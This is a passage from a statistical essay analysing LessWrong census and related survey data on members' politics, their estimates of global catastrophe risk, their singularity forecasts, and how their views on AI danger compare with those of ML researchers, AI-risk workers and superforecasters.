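| 2023 | 6 | 1.2% | 10 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1.2% | 13 |

Some of these people may have meant an older kind of reactionary politics, such as support for a traditional monarchy. In 2012, 19 people (1.6%) specifically called themselves "Moldbuggian". Others may have been joking, and joke answers distort the count more for a group this small. The recent decline could also be due to chance, because three people out of 258 is compatible with a true share from 0.2% to 3.4%.

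These figures are good evidence against the claim that the community as a whole is right-wing. Conservatives and reactionaries could have been a majority of LessWrong users in 2024 only if they were about 15 times less likely than everyone else to fill in the census. The party figures, the issue questions and the blog's surveys support the same conclusion. Respondents also don't seem to feel much affinity with reactionaries. When the 2024 census asked which political identity they found hardest to empathise with, 21.9% chose reactionaries, 22.3% chose communists and 1.9% chose libertarians.

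Calling the community libertarian is more defensible because many respondents choose that label, but more call themselves liberals or social democrats.

The surveys are much weaker evidence against a link with neoreaction. Most people have never heard of the movement, so a share of 1% or 2% may be far above the share in the general population. If one American in a thousand were a neoreactionary (an invented figure), even 1.2% would be twelve times the national rate. Reactionaries also outnumbered conservatives in every one of these questions from 2012 to 2014, which would be very unusual in almost any other group. The forum had few people on the right, but an unusually large proportion of them were on the far right. Conservatives outnumbered reactionaries in the two most recent censuses.

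Labels can also hide what people think about a particular issue. At least a quarter of those who rated "human biodiversity" in 2013, 2014 and 2022 viewed it favourably (the third quartile was 4 each time), although the average rating has always been slightly below the middle of the scale. In 2014 that quarter was about 330 people, while only 29 respondents called themselves neoreactionaries, so more than nine in ten of those sympathetic to the idea must have chosen another label. People who viewed the idea more favourably tended to approve less of feminism (a correlation of −0.36) and to support immigration less (−0.26). Critics who say the idea has a following among rationalists are right, even though very few respondents call themselves neoreactionaries.

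At least a quarter of respondents also gave the idea a 1 or a 2. The blog's readers gave it an average of 2.7 in 2017, the same as census respondents in 2013, though critics of Alexander might expect his readers to favor the idea more.

Respondents may also hide views that could damage them. The census is anonymous, which makes honesty safer, and three respondents in 2012 called themselves fascists. But outsiders can't check the most sensitive answers to the blog's survey, or see how they relate to respondents' political labels, because Alexander leaves those answers out of the public file.

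A headcount also does not measure influence. Metz and Sandifer were writing about ideas, prominent authors and who gets a hearing, and a few active people can matter a great deal there. In a forum argument about a diagram that placed LessWrong in a network of neoreactionary and related blogs, someone noted that two of the participants wrote for other blogs on the diagram. Participants also cited the latest survey at the time, in which neoreactionaries were a very small share of users. Both observations can be true, because the survey counts a silent reader and a prolific writer equally.

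The same gap exists on the blog, where visitors see comments about crime that are much harsher than readers' survey answers. Astral Codex Ten reported that when the 2025 survey asked what to do about a homeless encampment, most respondents wanted the police to arrest people who harassed others and otherwise leave the camp alone. Some of this majority also wanted anyone who seemed mentally ill to be institutionalised.

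The census is a poor way to test whether LessWrong is a gateway to neoreaction, because it would miss people who discovered neoreaction there and then lost interest in the forum. The share of reactionaries among respondents could stay at 1% or 2% for years whether or not LessWrong was steadily leading people to the movement. A better test would ask neoreactionaries where they first encountered its ideas and what they believed before. It would also need a comparison with other politically mixed forums, since some people on any large site will move to the far right, and some LessWrong users may have been talked out of it.

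## How likely do respondents think a global catastrophe is, and which do they fear most?

The 2023 census asked how probable it was "that the human race will make it to 2100 without any catastrophe", counting only a catastrophe "that wipes out more than 90% of humanity". Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* describes the question in nearly the same terms. According to *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments*, Screwtape has been reluctant to cut it or the other old probability questions because "putting probabilities on odd events seems a core skill for rationalists".

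The question covers catastrophes from any cause, including nuclear war, plague and asteroids, so each answer gives only an upper limit on the respondent's estimate of the danger from AI. Someone who thinks a catastrophe of this size has a 10% chance of happening can't consistently give more than 10% to one caused by AI. In 2024 at least a quarter of respondents answered 10% or less, so if they understood the question, at least a quarter think AI is unlikely to kill nine tenths of humanity this century. A high answer doesn't imply a high estimate for AI, because a respondent who answered 60% might have been thinking only of viruses.

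The question also differs from "existential risk" as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, which means a threat to humanity's whole long-term future. One forum user pointed out that a disaster could kill 95% of people and leave survivors who eventually recover and settle the galaxy, which would be a catastrophe under the census question but not an existential one in Bostrom's sense. An AI that took permanent control of the world but left most people alive would fit Bostrom's definition but not the census question.

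### The reversed heading

In 2022 and 2023, the question had the heading "P(Global catastrophic risk)", but its text asked for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so anyone who thought the risk was 30% should have answered 70. The published results kept the heading and did not convert the answers. As a result, *2022 Survey Results* appears to show that the typical respondent thought there was a 70% chance that 90% of humanity would die by 2100.

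Screwtape mentioned the mismatch in the write-up of the 2023 results, beside a chart far below the numbers. For 2024, Screwtape added "NOT" before "make it to 2100" so that the text matched the heading, and labelled the results "fixed".

The table shows the answers as published and then as estimates of risk, all in percentages. For every census before 2024, the risk estimate is 100 minus the published answer. This swaps the upper and lower quartiles, because the people most confident of survival see the least risk.

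| Census | Published mean | Published quartiles | Mean risk | Risk quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 67.6 | 50, 80, 90 | 32.4 | 10, 20, 50 |
| 2012 | 71.1 | 55, 80, 90 | 28.9 | 10, 20, 45 |
| 2022 | 59.2 | 30, 70, 88.25 | 40.8 | 11.75, 30, 70 |
| 2023 | 57.6 | 30, 65, 80 | 42.4 | 20, 35, 70 |
| 2024 | 38.7 | 10, 30, 65.25 | 38.7 | 10, 30, 65.25 |

The median estimate of the risk of a global catastrophe was 20% in 2012 and, after correction, 30% in 2022, 35% in 2023 and 30% in 2024. The 2012 figure is clear because Alexander's write-up correctly labelled the item "No catastrophic risk". Relying on the headings for the later censuses would give medians of 70%, 65% and 30%, a false rise and fall that could easily be attributed to the arrival of ChatGPT and people then getting used to it. The mean fell by 3.7 points between 2023 and 2024, but the margin of sampling error was about 4.9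 points, so there may have been no fall at all.

### What if people answered the heading?

Subtracting an answer from 100 corrects it only if the respondent read the question properly. In the comments on *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023), a respondent quoted the question and warned that it was "easy to answer the inverse if skimming". The form had about 150 questions, so some people were surely skimming by the time they reached this one.

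Suppose the true average risk estimate is R, and a share m of respondents answered the heading instead of the text. If the two groups have the same views on average, the "corrected" mean will be

(1 − m) × R + m × (100 − R)

because the correction turns the skimmers' answers upside down. This pulls the result towards 50. If the true average in 2023 was 38.7%, the same as in 2024, then the corrected figure of 42.4% would mean that about 16% of respondents had answered the heading. The same calculation for 2022 gives about 9%. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, so the published averages can't show whether one person in six got the question backwards or nobody did.

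The 2024 wording can also be misread. It asks for the probability that humanity will NOT make it to 2100 without a catastrophe, and one respondent asked Screwtape for a version with no negatives instead of two. Anyone who overlooked the "NOT" would have given the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. This mistake is probably rarer, since the heading and the text now agree and the word is in capitals, but it would also push the average towards 50.

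One way to find out how common these mistakes are is to give each version of the question to a random half of respondents. Screwtape did this in 2024 for a test of reasoning, using odd and even birth dates. Another is to compare some people's answers across years, using the identification key that lets Screwtape match them. Someone who answered 80 in 2023 and 20 in 2024 has a consistent view and read both questions correctly, while someone who answered 20 both times has either changed their mind completely or misread one of the questions.

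After the 2023 census, Screwtape named this question as a leading candidate to ask in exactly the same form every year, so that nobody could blame a change in the answers on the phrasing. The phrasing changed the next year, and although the correction was worth making, asking both versions for a year would have shown what difference it made. Screwtape said that old questions should be reworded this way when another respondent suggested changing a different one in 2024.

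### Did estimates rise as AI advanced?

On a common scale, respondents in the 2020s are more worried than those a decade earlier. The median estimate of the likelihood of a catastrophe rose from 20% in 2011 and 2012 to between 30% and 35% in the recent censuses. The mean rose by 9.8 percentage points between 2012 and 2024, with a margin of error of about 4.2 points.

The rise in the median from 20% to 30% understates the change in one respect. As Screwtape pointed out, the estimates should fall slowly if the world gets no more dangerous, because each year leaves less time before 2100 for anything to go wrong. A 20% risk over the 87 years left in late 2012 is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.26% a year, which would give a risk of about 17.5% over the 75 years left at the end of 2024. The actual median of 30% is equivalent to about 0.48% a year, so the typical respondent's implied annual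 risk has nearly doubled.

Misreading probably doesn't account for the rise. If everyone understood the question in 2012 and the true average stayed at 28.9%, about 32% of respondents would have had to answer backwards in 2023, and about 23% in 2024, when the heading was no longer misleading. Some respondents probably misread the early versions too. At some point the heading was "P(xrisk)", short for existential risk, which contradicts the text in the same way. If one person in ten misread the question in both 2012 and 2023, the real rise between those years would be 16.9 points instead of the 13.5 in the table.

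Another possibility is that the census now reaches a more worried group. The forum user who analysed the 2011 answers combined karma, reading of the Sequences and time in the community into one measure of commitment, and found that among 822 respondents, the more committed thought a catastrophe was more likely. Respondents are now more committed on average, and the share who have read nearly all of the Sequences rose by about 16 points between 2012 and 2024. But for that shift to raise the mean by 9.8 points, those readers' estimates would have to be implausibly high, about 60 points above everyone else's. A change in who hears about the census could still matter in ways that this measure misses.

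The rise is therefore probably real, but AI is only one possible reason for it. Between the 2012 and 2022 censuses, a pandemic also killed millions of people, and Russia, a nuclear power, invaded Ukraine. The survey results only partly support AI as the explanation. Respondents now expect the singularity much sooner than they did in 2012, which suggests that they took AI progress seriously. But the 2022 census opened two months after ChatGPT was released, and over the next two years, while AI systems improved very quickly, the average risk estimate went from 40.8% to 42.4% to 38.7%. With these sample sizes, a real increase of two or three points could have gone undetected, but a large one would probably have shown up.

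It is hard to say when in the preceding decade the increase happened. Screwtape's *2022 Less Wrong Census/Survey* reported in January 2023 that many download links for old surveys were dead, and that the only LessWrong data recovered so far came from 2014 and 2016. The 2016 file labels the probability questions with numbers instead of names, and Screwtape charted them assuming they were in the same order as in earlier years. If that is wrong, the 2016 point on the catastrophe chart belongs to a different question.

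The answers seem to have been steady in the early surveys. Alexander noted in 2011 that most of the probability estimates were within a point or two of those from 2009, despite the much larger sample. He took this as evidence that they reflected prevailing rationalist opinion rather than the views of one random group. The similarity is good evidence that the results were not due to chance, but selection bias could have affected both surveys in the same way.

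### Why there is no single community estimate

In the 2024 survey, the median estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe was 30%, but respondents disagreed widely. A quarter put the risk at 10% or lower, and another quarter put it at 65.25% or higher. The odds of catastrophe at the upper quartile are about 17 times those at the lower quartile.

With 10,000 respondents, the margin of error on the 2024 mean would fall from about four points to well under one. The standard deviation, which measures how much respondents disagree, would still be about 31 points.

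Disagreement has also grown. The middle half of the estimates ran from 10% to 45% in 2012 and from 10% to 65.25% in 2024. The lower quartile was also 10% in 2011, so most of the change is among the higher estimates. Some of the very high answers may come from optimists who gave their chance of survival by mistake. Someone who sees a 10% risk but misreads the question this way is recorded as seeing a 90% risk, so even a few such errors affect the upper quartile more than the median.

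Because opinions are so spread out, the median also depends heavily on who takes part. If forum users who put the risk above 30% were three times as likely as others to fill in the census, the median for all users would be between 10% and 30%. If they were a third as likely, the median would be between 30% and about 65%.

In 2011, Alexander found that people who saw more risk were also more likely to believe in global warming, to think that their IQ was above the average for respondents, and to believe in intelligent aliens. The link with aliens had also appeared in 2009, and it puzzled him both times. A commenter suggested that it came from the Great Filter argument. According to this argument, there is no sign of civilisations spreading from star to star, so something must usually stop them from arising or from getting that far. If intelligent life is common, the obstacle probably comes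 after the stage that humans have reached. People who accept this reasoning will therefore be more pessimistic about humanity's future the more common they think intelligent life is.

Meeting other rationalists in person seems to make little difference. Among 160 people in 2022, the correlation between regular meetup attendance and the answer to the catastrophe question was 0.001. This is compatible with the 2011 finding about committed members, because the earlier measure didn't include meetups and a weak relationship could easily go unnoticed in such a small sample.

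### Which catastrophe they feared most

Alexander's censuses also asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. One option, "unfriendly AI", means a very powerful AI whose goals conflict with human survival. The percentages here are shares of the people who chose one of the eight options (985 in 2011 and 1,086 in 2012).

| Likeliest catastrophe | 2011 | 2012 |
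|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 (19.7%) | 272 (25.0%) |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 (18.3%) | 160 (14.7%) |
| Nuclear war | 151 (15.3%) | 155 (14.3%) |
| Environmental collapse | 145 (14.7%) | 171 (15.7%) |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 (13.6%) | 137 (12.6%) |
| Natural pandemic | 89 (9.0%) | 99 (9.1%) |
| Nanotechnology | 46 (4.7%) | 49 (4.5%) |
| Asteroid | 46 (4.7%) | 43 (4.0%) |

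Engineered pandemics came first in both 2011 and 2012. AI was a close second in 2011 and third in 2012, when environmental collapse came second. The fall in AI's share is slightly larger than chance would normally produce, but only 16 votes separated second place from fourth in 2012, so the order of second, third and fourth that year means little.

This surprised people on a forum whose founder, Yudkowsky, had spent years warning about AI. One user observed that 38.5% of the 2011 respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5% of all respondents had chosen AI. The user thought this looked bad for the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on the problem, and wondered whether the issue was too hard to grasp, the institute had explained it badly, or the respondents were right. Another user replied that if 83.5% had chosen AI, people would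 have called it groupthink.

In 2012, respondents whose field was computing or AI answered much like respondents as a whole. Among them, 14.4% thought AI was the most likely catastrophe, compared with 13.5% overall, and 23.7% chose engineered pandemics, compared with 23% overall. Commitment to the forum mattered more, since the 2011 analysis found that more committed members were more likely to name AI.

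The ranking depends partly on how Alexander divided up the risks. He split pandemics into two options, which together drew 34% of the votes in 2012, more than twice as many as any other option. One reader wondered whether the forum was focusing on the wrong dangers. But the 90% threshold probably raises pandemics in the ranking, because a plague that killed 95% of people would count even though it left survivors. Someone could reasonably believe that a plague is the most likely way for 90% of people to die and that AI is the most likely cause of human extinction.

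A vote for the most likely cause is also weak evidence of how likely the respondent thinks that cause is. If every respondent gave engineered pandemics a 6% chance and AI a 5% chance, pandemics would get all of the votes. A respondent who put the total risk at 20%, the median in 2012, and named AI could have given AI anywhere from about 2.5%, if they spread the risk almost evenly over the list, to the full 20%. This range assumes that the eight options cover everything and don't overlap.

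None of the results published since the census was revived include this question, so they can't show whether respondents now fear AI more than pandemics. The closest question, supplied by LessWrong's staff in 2023, was whether the forum's shift to so much AI alignment content had been good for the world. The average answer was 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, and 60% of respondents answered 7 or higher. However, someone could approve of the attention AI gets and still think a pandemic is more likely.

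The recent censuses don't ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe either. In the discussion of the 2023 draft, one participant listed the AI questions and put the general catastrophe question under "tangential". For the 2025 census, *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* mentions no new question on AI catastrophe. The 2025 form covered AI less than the previous one because it dropped the questions about language models. When a respondent asked about them in the comments on *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), Screwtape replied that the aim had been to shorten the form.

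Adding one question that asks only about catastrophes caused by AI, with the same date and 90% threshold, would fill most of the gap. Dividing each person's answer by their estimate for all causes would show how much of the danger they attribute to AI. An AI estimate higher than the total would also show that the person had misread one of the questions.

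## When do respondents expect the singularity?

"Singularity" usually means the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. The census uses the word without defining it. namespace's *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) quotes the question in full. It begins "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" and asks for the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, assuming that it happens at all. The form told respondents to leave the question blank if they thought a singularity was too unlikely for that assumption.

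When a survey doesn't define the singularity, respondents may have quite different events in mind. A few have given dates that had already passed, and nobody can show that they are wrong without first deciding what counts as a singularity.

The table shows the quartiles of the answers. The last column gives the years from the survey to the median date, counted from 2023 for the 2022 census. A dash marks a missing figure.

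| Census | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Years to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | 2067 | – | 58 |
| 2011 | 2050 | 2080 | 2150 | 69 |
| 2014 | 2060 | 2090 | 2150 | 76 |
| 2016 | – | 2080 | 2150 | 64 |
| 2022 | 2035 | 2042.5 | 2060 | 19.5 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 | 17 |
| 2024 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 | 16 |

The third quartile was also 2150 in 2012 and 2013, so it stayed the same for five surveys in a row.

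Respondents' predictions for the singularity at first moved later, from 2067 in 2009 to 2090 in 2014. People at AI conferences between 2009 and 2012 gave earlier dates, though for human-level AI, which is an earlier milestone. Their medians were mostly 2040 to 2050, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*. In 2011, some people wondered whether the catastrophe question, which mentions the year 2100, had drawn respondents' answers towards that date. This effect can't be very strong, because the recent censuses also mention 2100 and their median answer is 60 years earlier.

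### The jump between 2016 and 2022

The median date moved 37.5 years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Screwtape noticed that the 2022 median was earlier than the 2016 first quartile, and that the 2022 third quartile was earlier than the 2016 median. Only 135 people gave a date in 2022, but chance can't explain a change this large. Allowing for sampling error with that many answers, the true median should fall between the 42nd and 58th percentiles of the dates given, well before 2060.

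Screwtape attributes this to progress in AI. In 2017, DeepMind published AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT by the time the 2022 census opened. The gap in the surveys covers what Screwtape called "the biggest AI acceleration in my lifetime".

People working or studying in AI rose from 2.8% of respondents in *2014 Survey Results* to 18.0% in *2022 Survey Results*, but this increase is too small to account for the shift to earlier dates. In 2014, no more than a quarter of the dates were before 2060. If everyone outside AI had still answered that way in 2022, and everyone in AI had given a date before 2043, at most about 38% of all dates would have been before 2043, but about half were.

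Respondents were also older by 2022, but age probably has little effect on when they expect the singularity. *2014 Survey Results* reports many correlations, but only one involves singularity dates, a weak one (0.13) between later dates and belief in supernatural events.

Changes in recruitment do not seem to affect the answers much either. The 2016 survey reached people across the community and had twice as many respondents as the one before, but the median answer only moved from 2090 to 2080. In 2023, podcasts and a banner helped triple the number of responses, and the median moved by two and a half years.

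A change in the forum itself is harder to rule out. LessWrong had far more material on AI by 2022, which would attract people who expect powerful AI soon and might put off those who don't. Every recent census would share that bias, however Screwtape advertised it. For this to explain the whole jump, people who expect an early singularity would have to have become at least three times as likely as others to take part, compared with 2014. Differences of that size are possible in a volunteer survey. But it would also mean that hardly anyone changed their mind during six years of rapid AI progress, which is hard to believe. The most likely explanation is that most of the jump was a real change of opinion and that the forum's growing focus on AI made it look larger.

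It is unclear when the median fell, because the 2020 survey covered only demographics and Screwtape's charts have no data from the small 2017 survey. It could have fallen steadily from 2016, or suddenly, either after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 or in the two months after ChatGPT appeared. A steady fall would suggest that people were responding to a long series of results, while a sudden one could have been excitement about a single product. If so, the excitement lasted, since the median was still 2040 in December 2024.

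As with the catastrophe question, comparing the same people's answers over time would be a better test. If the 45 repeat respondents in the 2022 census had changed their own predicted dates by decades, a change in the forum's membership could not explain that shift.

Past predictions about AI are also a reason for caution about the new dates. Armstrong and Sotala studied a large database of these predictions. *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reported that many were for 15 to 25 years ahead, whether people made them in the 1950s or the 2000s, and that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. The medians from LessWrong's early respondents were about 60 to 75 years away, but the recent medians, at 16 to 20 years, fall within the 15-to-25-year range.

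The median predicted date for the singularity moved slightly earlier between the 2022 and 2024 censuses. If respondents always expected the singularity in about 20 years, the 2024 median would have been about two years later than the 2022 median, but two years is a short period for testing this.

The same study found no support for the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict a technology will arrive just in time to save them from dying. One forum user had already noticed that the 2011 answers didn't fit it. The median respondent was 25 and could expect to live until about 2061, 19 years before the median date. The 2024 answers are too early to fit the law, since a respondent of the median age would be only 47 in 2040.

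### Should the forecasts be converging?

Since the 2022 census, the first quartile has fallen from 2035 to 2032, while the third has stayed at 2060. This puzzled Screwtape, who thought that forecasts of when something will happen "should ideally converge over time."

Part of the answer may be that people like round numbers. If a hypothetical 10% of respondents answered exactly 2060, the third quartile would be 2060 whenever between 65% and 75% of all respondents gave earlier dates. Opinion among the later half could therefore shift quite a lot without moving the quartile. This would also explain why the third quartile was 2150 five times in a row. People who expect the singularity soon are more likely to choose a particular year, such as 2032, so the first quartile moves more easily.

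The expectation that forecasts will converge is also doubtful. Suppose someone thinks the singularity has a 4% chance of happening in any given year, provided that it hasn't happened yet. That implies about a 25% chance within 7 years, 50% within 17 and 75% within 34. If a year passes without a singularity, all three dates move one year later and the range stays as wide as before. Forecasts for something like a building tend to narrow because anyone can see how much of it is finished, but they narrow much less when nobody agrees on how much work is left.

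The quartiles also measure how much respondents disagree with each other, not how unsure each one is. Every respondent could become more confident in their own estimate while the quartiles moved further apart. AI progress might have this effect if it brings forward the estimates of people who think current methods are enough, but not those of people who think a further breakthrough is necessary.

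The gap between the first and third quartiles of predicted dates shrank from 100 years in 2011 to 28 in 2024, but both quartiles also moved closer to the present. Relative to the time left, respondents disagree at least as much as they used to. The wait expected at the third quartile was 3.6 times as long as at the first in 2011 (139 years against 39) and 4.5 times as long in 2024 (36 years against 8).

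### Answers in the far future

A few respondents give dates thousands of years away, which makes the mean useless until someone removes them.

| Census | Mean of all answers | Answers removed | Mean of the rest | Median before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9476 | 3 | 2059 | 2042.5, 2043 |
| 2023 | 2051 | 14 | 2059 | 2040, 2040 |
| 2024 | 2677 | 8 | 2062 | 2040, 2040 |

In 2024, Screwtape removed every date in the past or after 3000. The eight deleted answers averaged about 17,500 and had raised the mean by more than 600 years. The 2016 mean was about the year 81 quadrillion because one person had entered a 1 followed by twenty zeros, as the published total and standard deviation show.

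Alexander blamed the 2009 survey's mean singularity year of 9899 on a single answer of 100,000. That can't be the full explanation if more than 100 people answered, because one such answer would have raised the mean by less than 1,000 years. Either other people gave huge numbers too, or the single answer was really a million.

Even the trimmed means are hard to compare, because the cutoffs differ. *2014 Survey Results* says the mean depends on "which stupid responses we choose to delete". In 2023, Screwtape first removed only the dates in the past, which gave a mean of 2071, and then also removed everything from 2500 onwards, which gave 2059. The 2024 mean included a cluster of answers at 2500. The mean therefore fell by nine years or rose by four between 2023 and 2024, depending on which 2023 figure is used.

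Using the median avoids the choice. It also works well for far-future answers. Someone who writes 100,000 may mean that the singularity is extremely unlikely, and with the median that answer counts as a late date, but its exact size has no effect.

### People who left the question blank

People who think there will be no singularity are told to skip the question, so the medians describe only those who gave a date. Trimming can't fix this. Screwtape found that the question's wording had barely changed over the years, except for the instruction on when to leave it blank.

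In 2024, 262 people answered the cryonics question but only 201 gave a singularity date, which suggests that roughly 61 (23%) skipped the singularity question. If all 61 meant "never" and were ranked after everyone who gave a date, the median for the 262 would fall between 2040 and 2060. The third quartile would move from 2060 to one of the five latest dates given, probably 2500 or later. Some of the 61 will have skipped the question because they had no opinion, so the true effect is smaller, but the third quartile still depends on how an analyst treats people who skipped.

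By the same measure, about 25% of people skipped the question in 2016 and 22% in the 2022 census, so blank answers don't explain the jump after 2016.

Respondents who do answer give a date on the assumption that a singularity will happen. Someone who thinks it has a 30% chance of ever happening, and that if it does it is equally likely to come before or after 2045, should answer 2045. But that person sees only a 15% chance of a singularity by then. A median answer of 2040 therefore doesn't mean that the typical respondent sees a 50% chance of a singularity by 2040.

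Another question from 2016 asked when automation would leave most people in the respondent's country struggling to find work. The median answer was 2050, 30 years before the median singularity date. Namespace acknowledged that this question had a similar flaw. The form told people to leave it blank if they thought this would never happen, so nobody could tell them apart from people who hadn't seen the question.

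### When will AI do experts' work?

The 2023 census also asked when AI would be able to do the "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". The 425 answers had quartiles of 2026, 2030 and 2035. The median was ten years earlier than the median singularity date in the same census, so respondents as a group expected a delay between AI that can do experts' work and the singularity.

This wording is ambiguous too, because it doesn't specify whether AI must do all such tasks or only some, or how reliably. Thirty-one people gave 2023 or an earlier year, and some argued that OpenAI's GPT models already qualified. Screwtape conceded that they had a point about the wording. Removing their answers moved the first quartile to 2027 and left the median and third quartile unchanged. The published 2024 results don't include the question.

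At least a quarter of respondents expected AI to reach this level by 2026. The wording is loose, so an AI that can do only some expert tasks would make their prediction correct on one reading and wrong on the other.

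## How do their views on AI danger compare with those of other groups?

The recent LessWrong censuses cover catastrophes from any cause, so the most direct question about AI comes from Alexander's blog survey. In the form for *2022 ACX Survey Results*, Alexander asked readers for "the percent chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100". The census question has the same deadline, and many census respondents also filled in Alexander's form. The wording of Alexander's question is still loose, since readers could disagree about whether an AI that ruled over everyone had destroyed humanity.

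The question appeared near the end of a long survey, between one about whether COVID had changed people's flying habits and one about the price of Bitcoin in 2030, so respondents had not just read an argument for or against the danger of AI.

In the 2025 blog survey, readers instead reported how worried they were about existential risk from AI, and 17% were extremely worried. These answers can't be converted into probabilities, because one person may be extremely worried by a 5% chance that everyone dies, while another may think the chance is 50% and feel mostly resigned.

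Respondents to the 2023 census mostly approved of the forum's shift towards AI alignment, with an average score of 6.7 out of 10, but 119 of the 452 people who answered (26%) gave 5 or less. Screwtape read the written answers about the best and worst things about the forum and found that AI content was common in both. Some people who gave low scores might be very worried about AI and believe that all this discussion has sped up its development.

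### Machine-learning researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. According to *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the median respondent in the 2022 survey gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median was also 5% in 2016.

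The 2022 median of 5% would have doubled if about three more respondents in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%. That year, 48% of respondents answered 10% or more, and a quarter answered zero. At least half must have answered 5% or less for the median to be 5%, so almost nobody can have answered from 6% to 9%.

This may explain an odd result from the same survey. The median estimate was 5% for human extinction caused by AI in general, but 10% for extinction or similar ruin caused by humans failing to control AI, which is a narrower event. AI Impacts suggested that the estimates might differ simply because different people answered the two questions.

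The median held steady, but *How bad a future do ML researchers expect* shows that the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Similarly, most of the change on LessWrong since 2012 has been among people with high estimates.

Critics argue that the 2023 survey's questions encourage alarm. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many took an "AI-doomer" point of view. He was among the about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, but declined after reading the questions. If other sceptics did the same, the published estimates are too high.

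AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers a related objection, that unconcerned people might have started the survey and then quit. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. Even if the 5% who quit were the least concerned, and the next least concerned 5% skipped the second extinction question, the medians would still be 5%. But this doesn't account for people like Dietterich who never started, and only 2,778 people, about one in seven of those invited, took part.

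AI researchers appear much less concerned about existential risk when asked what worries them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, in which only 3% named existential risk as their greatest concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

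Concern about AI also seems to increase with familiarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about it. Both could be true of LessWrong, which attracts people interested in AI risk who then read much more about it.

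### People who work on AI risk

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). Forty-four replied. Their median estimate was 20% that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical safety research, and 30% that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

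These questions cover far more than extinction, since even a happy future might count if it could have been vastly better. One person who answered 20% to both questions said the number would be lower if the questions covered only a destroyed world or a terrible future. Another answered 50% to the second question but thought the most plausible narrow reading would lower that to about 15%.

Bensinger worked at MIRI, where several people were known for high estimates of AI risk, and warned that this might have affected the answers. But the results were lower than Bensinger expected. In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In 2021, 11 of the 19 such researchers who responded (58%) gave an answer above 10% to a similar question.

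Carlier, Clarke and Schuett published a similar survey soon afterwards. They asked for the chance of any existential catastrophe due to AI, whereas Bensinger asked about narrower causes, so their figures should have been at least as high. Their median was only 10%, although their mean was 23%. The two surveys reached different people, and the answer format may also have contributed to the difference. Bensinger's respondents wrote in a number, while the other survey offered a list with 15 options at or below 10%, starting at 0.0001%. People who are unsure of their own estimate may take the middle of such a list as a hint about what is reasonable.

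Some respondents may also give lower figures than they believe. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Bensinger's post, one person recalled taking a survey of alignment and strategy researchers in August 2020. They felt odd about answering 65% to questions where they expected reputable effective altruists to say 10%, and worried about making the community look weird, but gave their true estimate anyway.

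The most recent figures from this group come from a February 2026 survey by the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. Fifty-nine people who were about to attend agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The question didn't mention AI, and one person said most of their estimate came from dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

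The same people gave a median date of 2033 for an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than humans. LessWrong users in the 2024 census gave a median date of 2040 for the singularity. They don't necessarily expect slower progress, because many people think a singularity would come some years after AGI.

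Forty-three of the 59 leaders wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. They leaned slightly towards spending less than now on the risk of AI systems seizing power for themselves.

One critic thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about AI safety, and that the organisers had promoted essays about AI-enabled dictatorship before polling attendees. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. That reply doesn't address the complaint about who was invited. People who think AGI is a century away are also unlikely to become leaders in this field or to go to such a meeting.

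### Forecasters and the public

Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, give far lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the tournament's AI experts. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, so part of their optimism came from doubting that it would arrive by then. In a 2025 survey, superforecasters gave a median of 0.15% for a similar question, though it asked only for an intuitive impression.

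Superforecasters' track records are a good reason to take these numbers seriously, but they earned those records on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Nobody has tested them on events several decades away.

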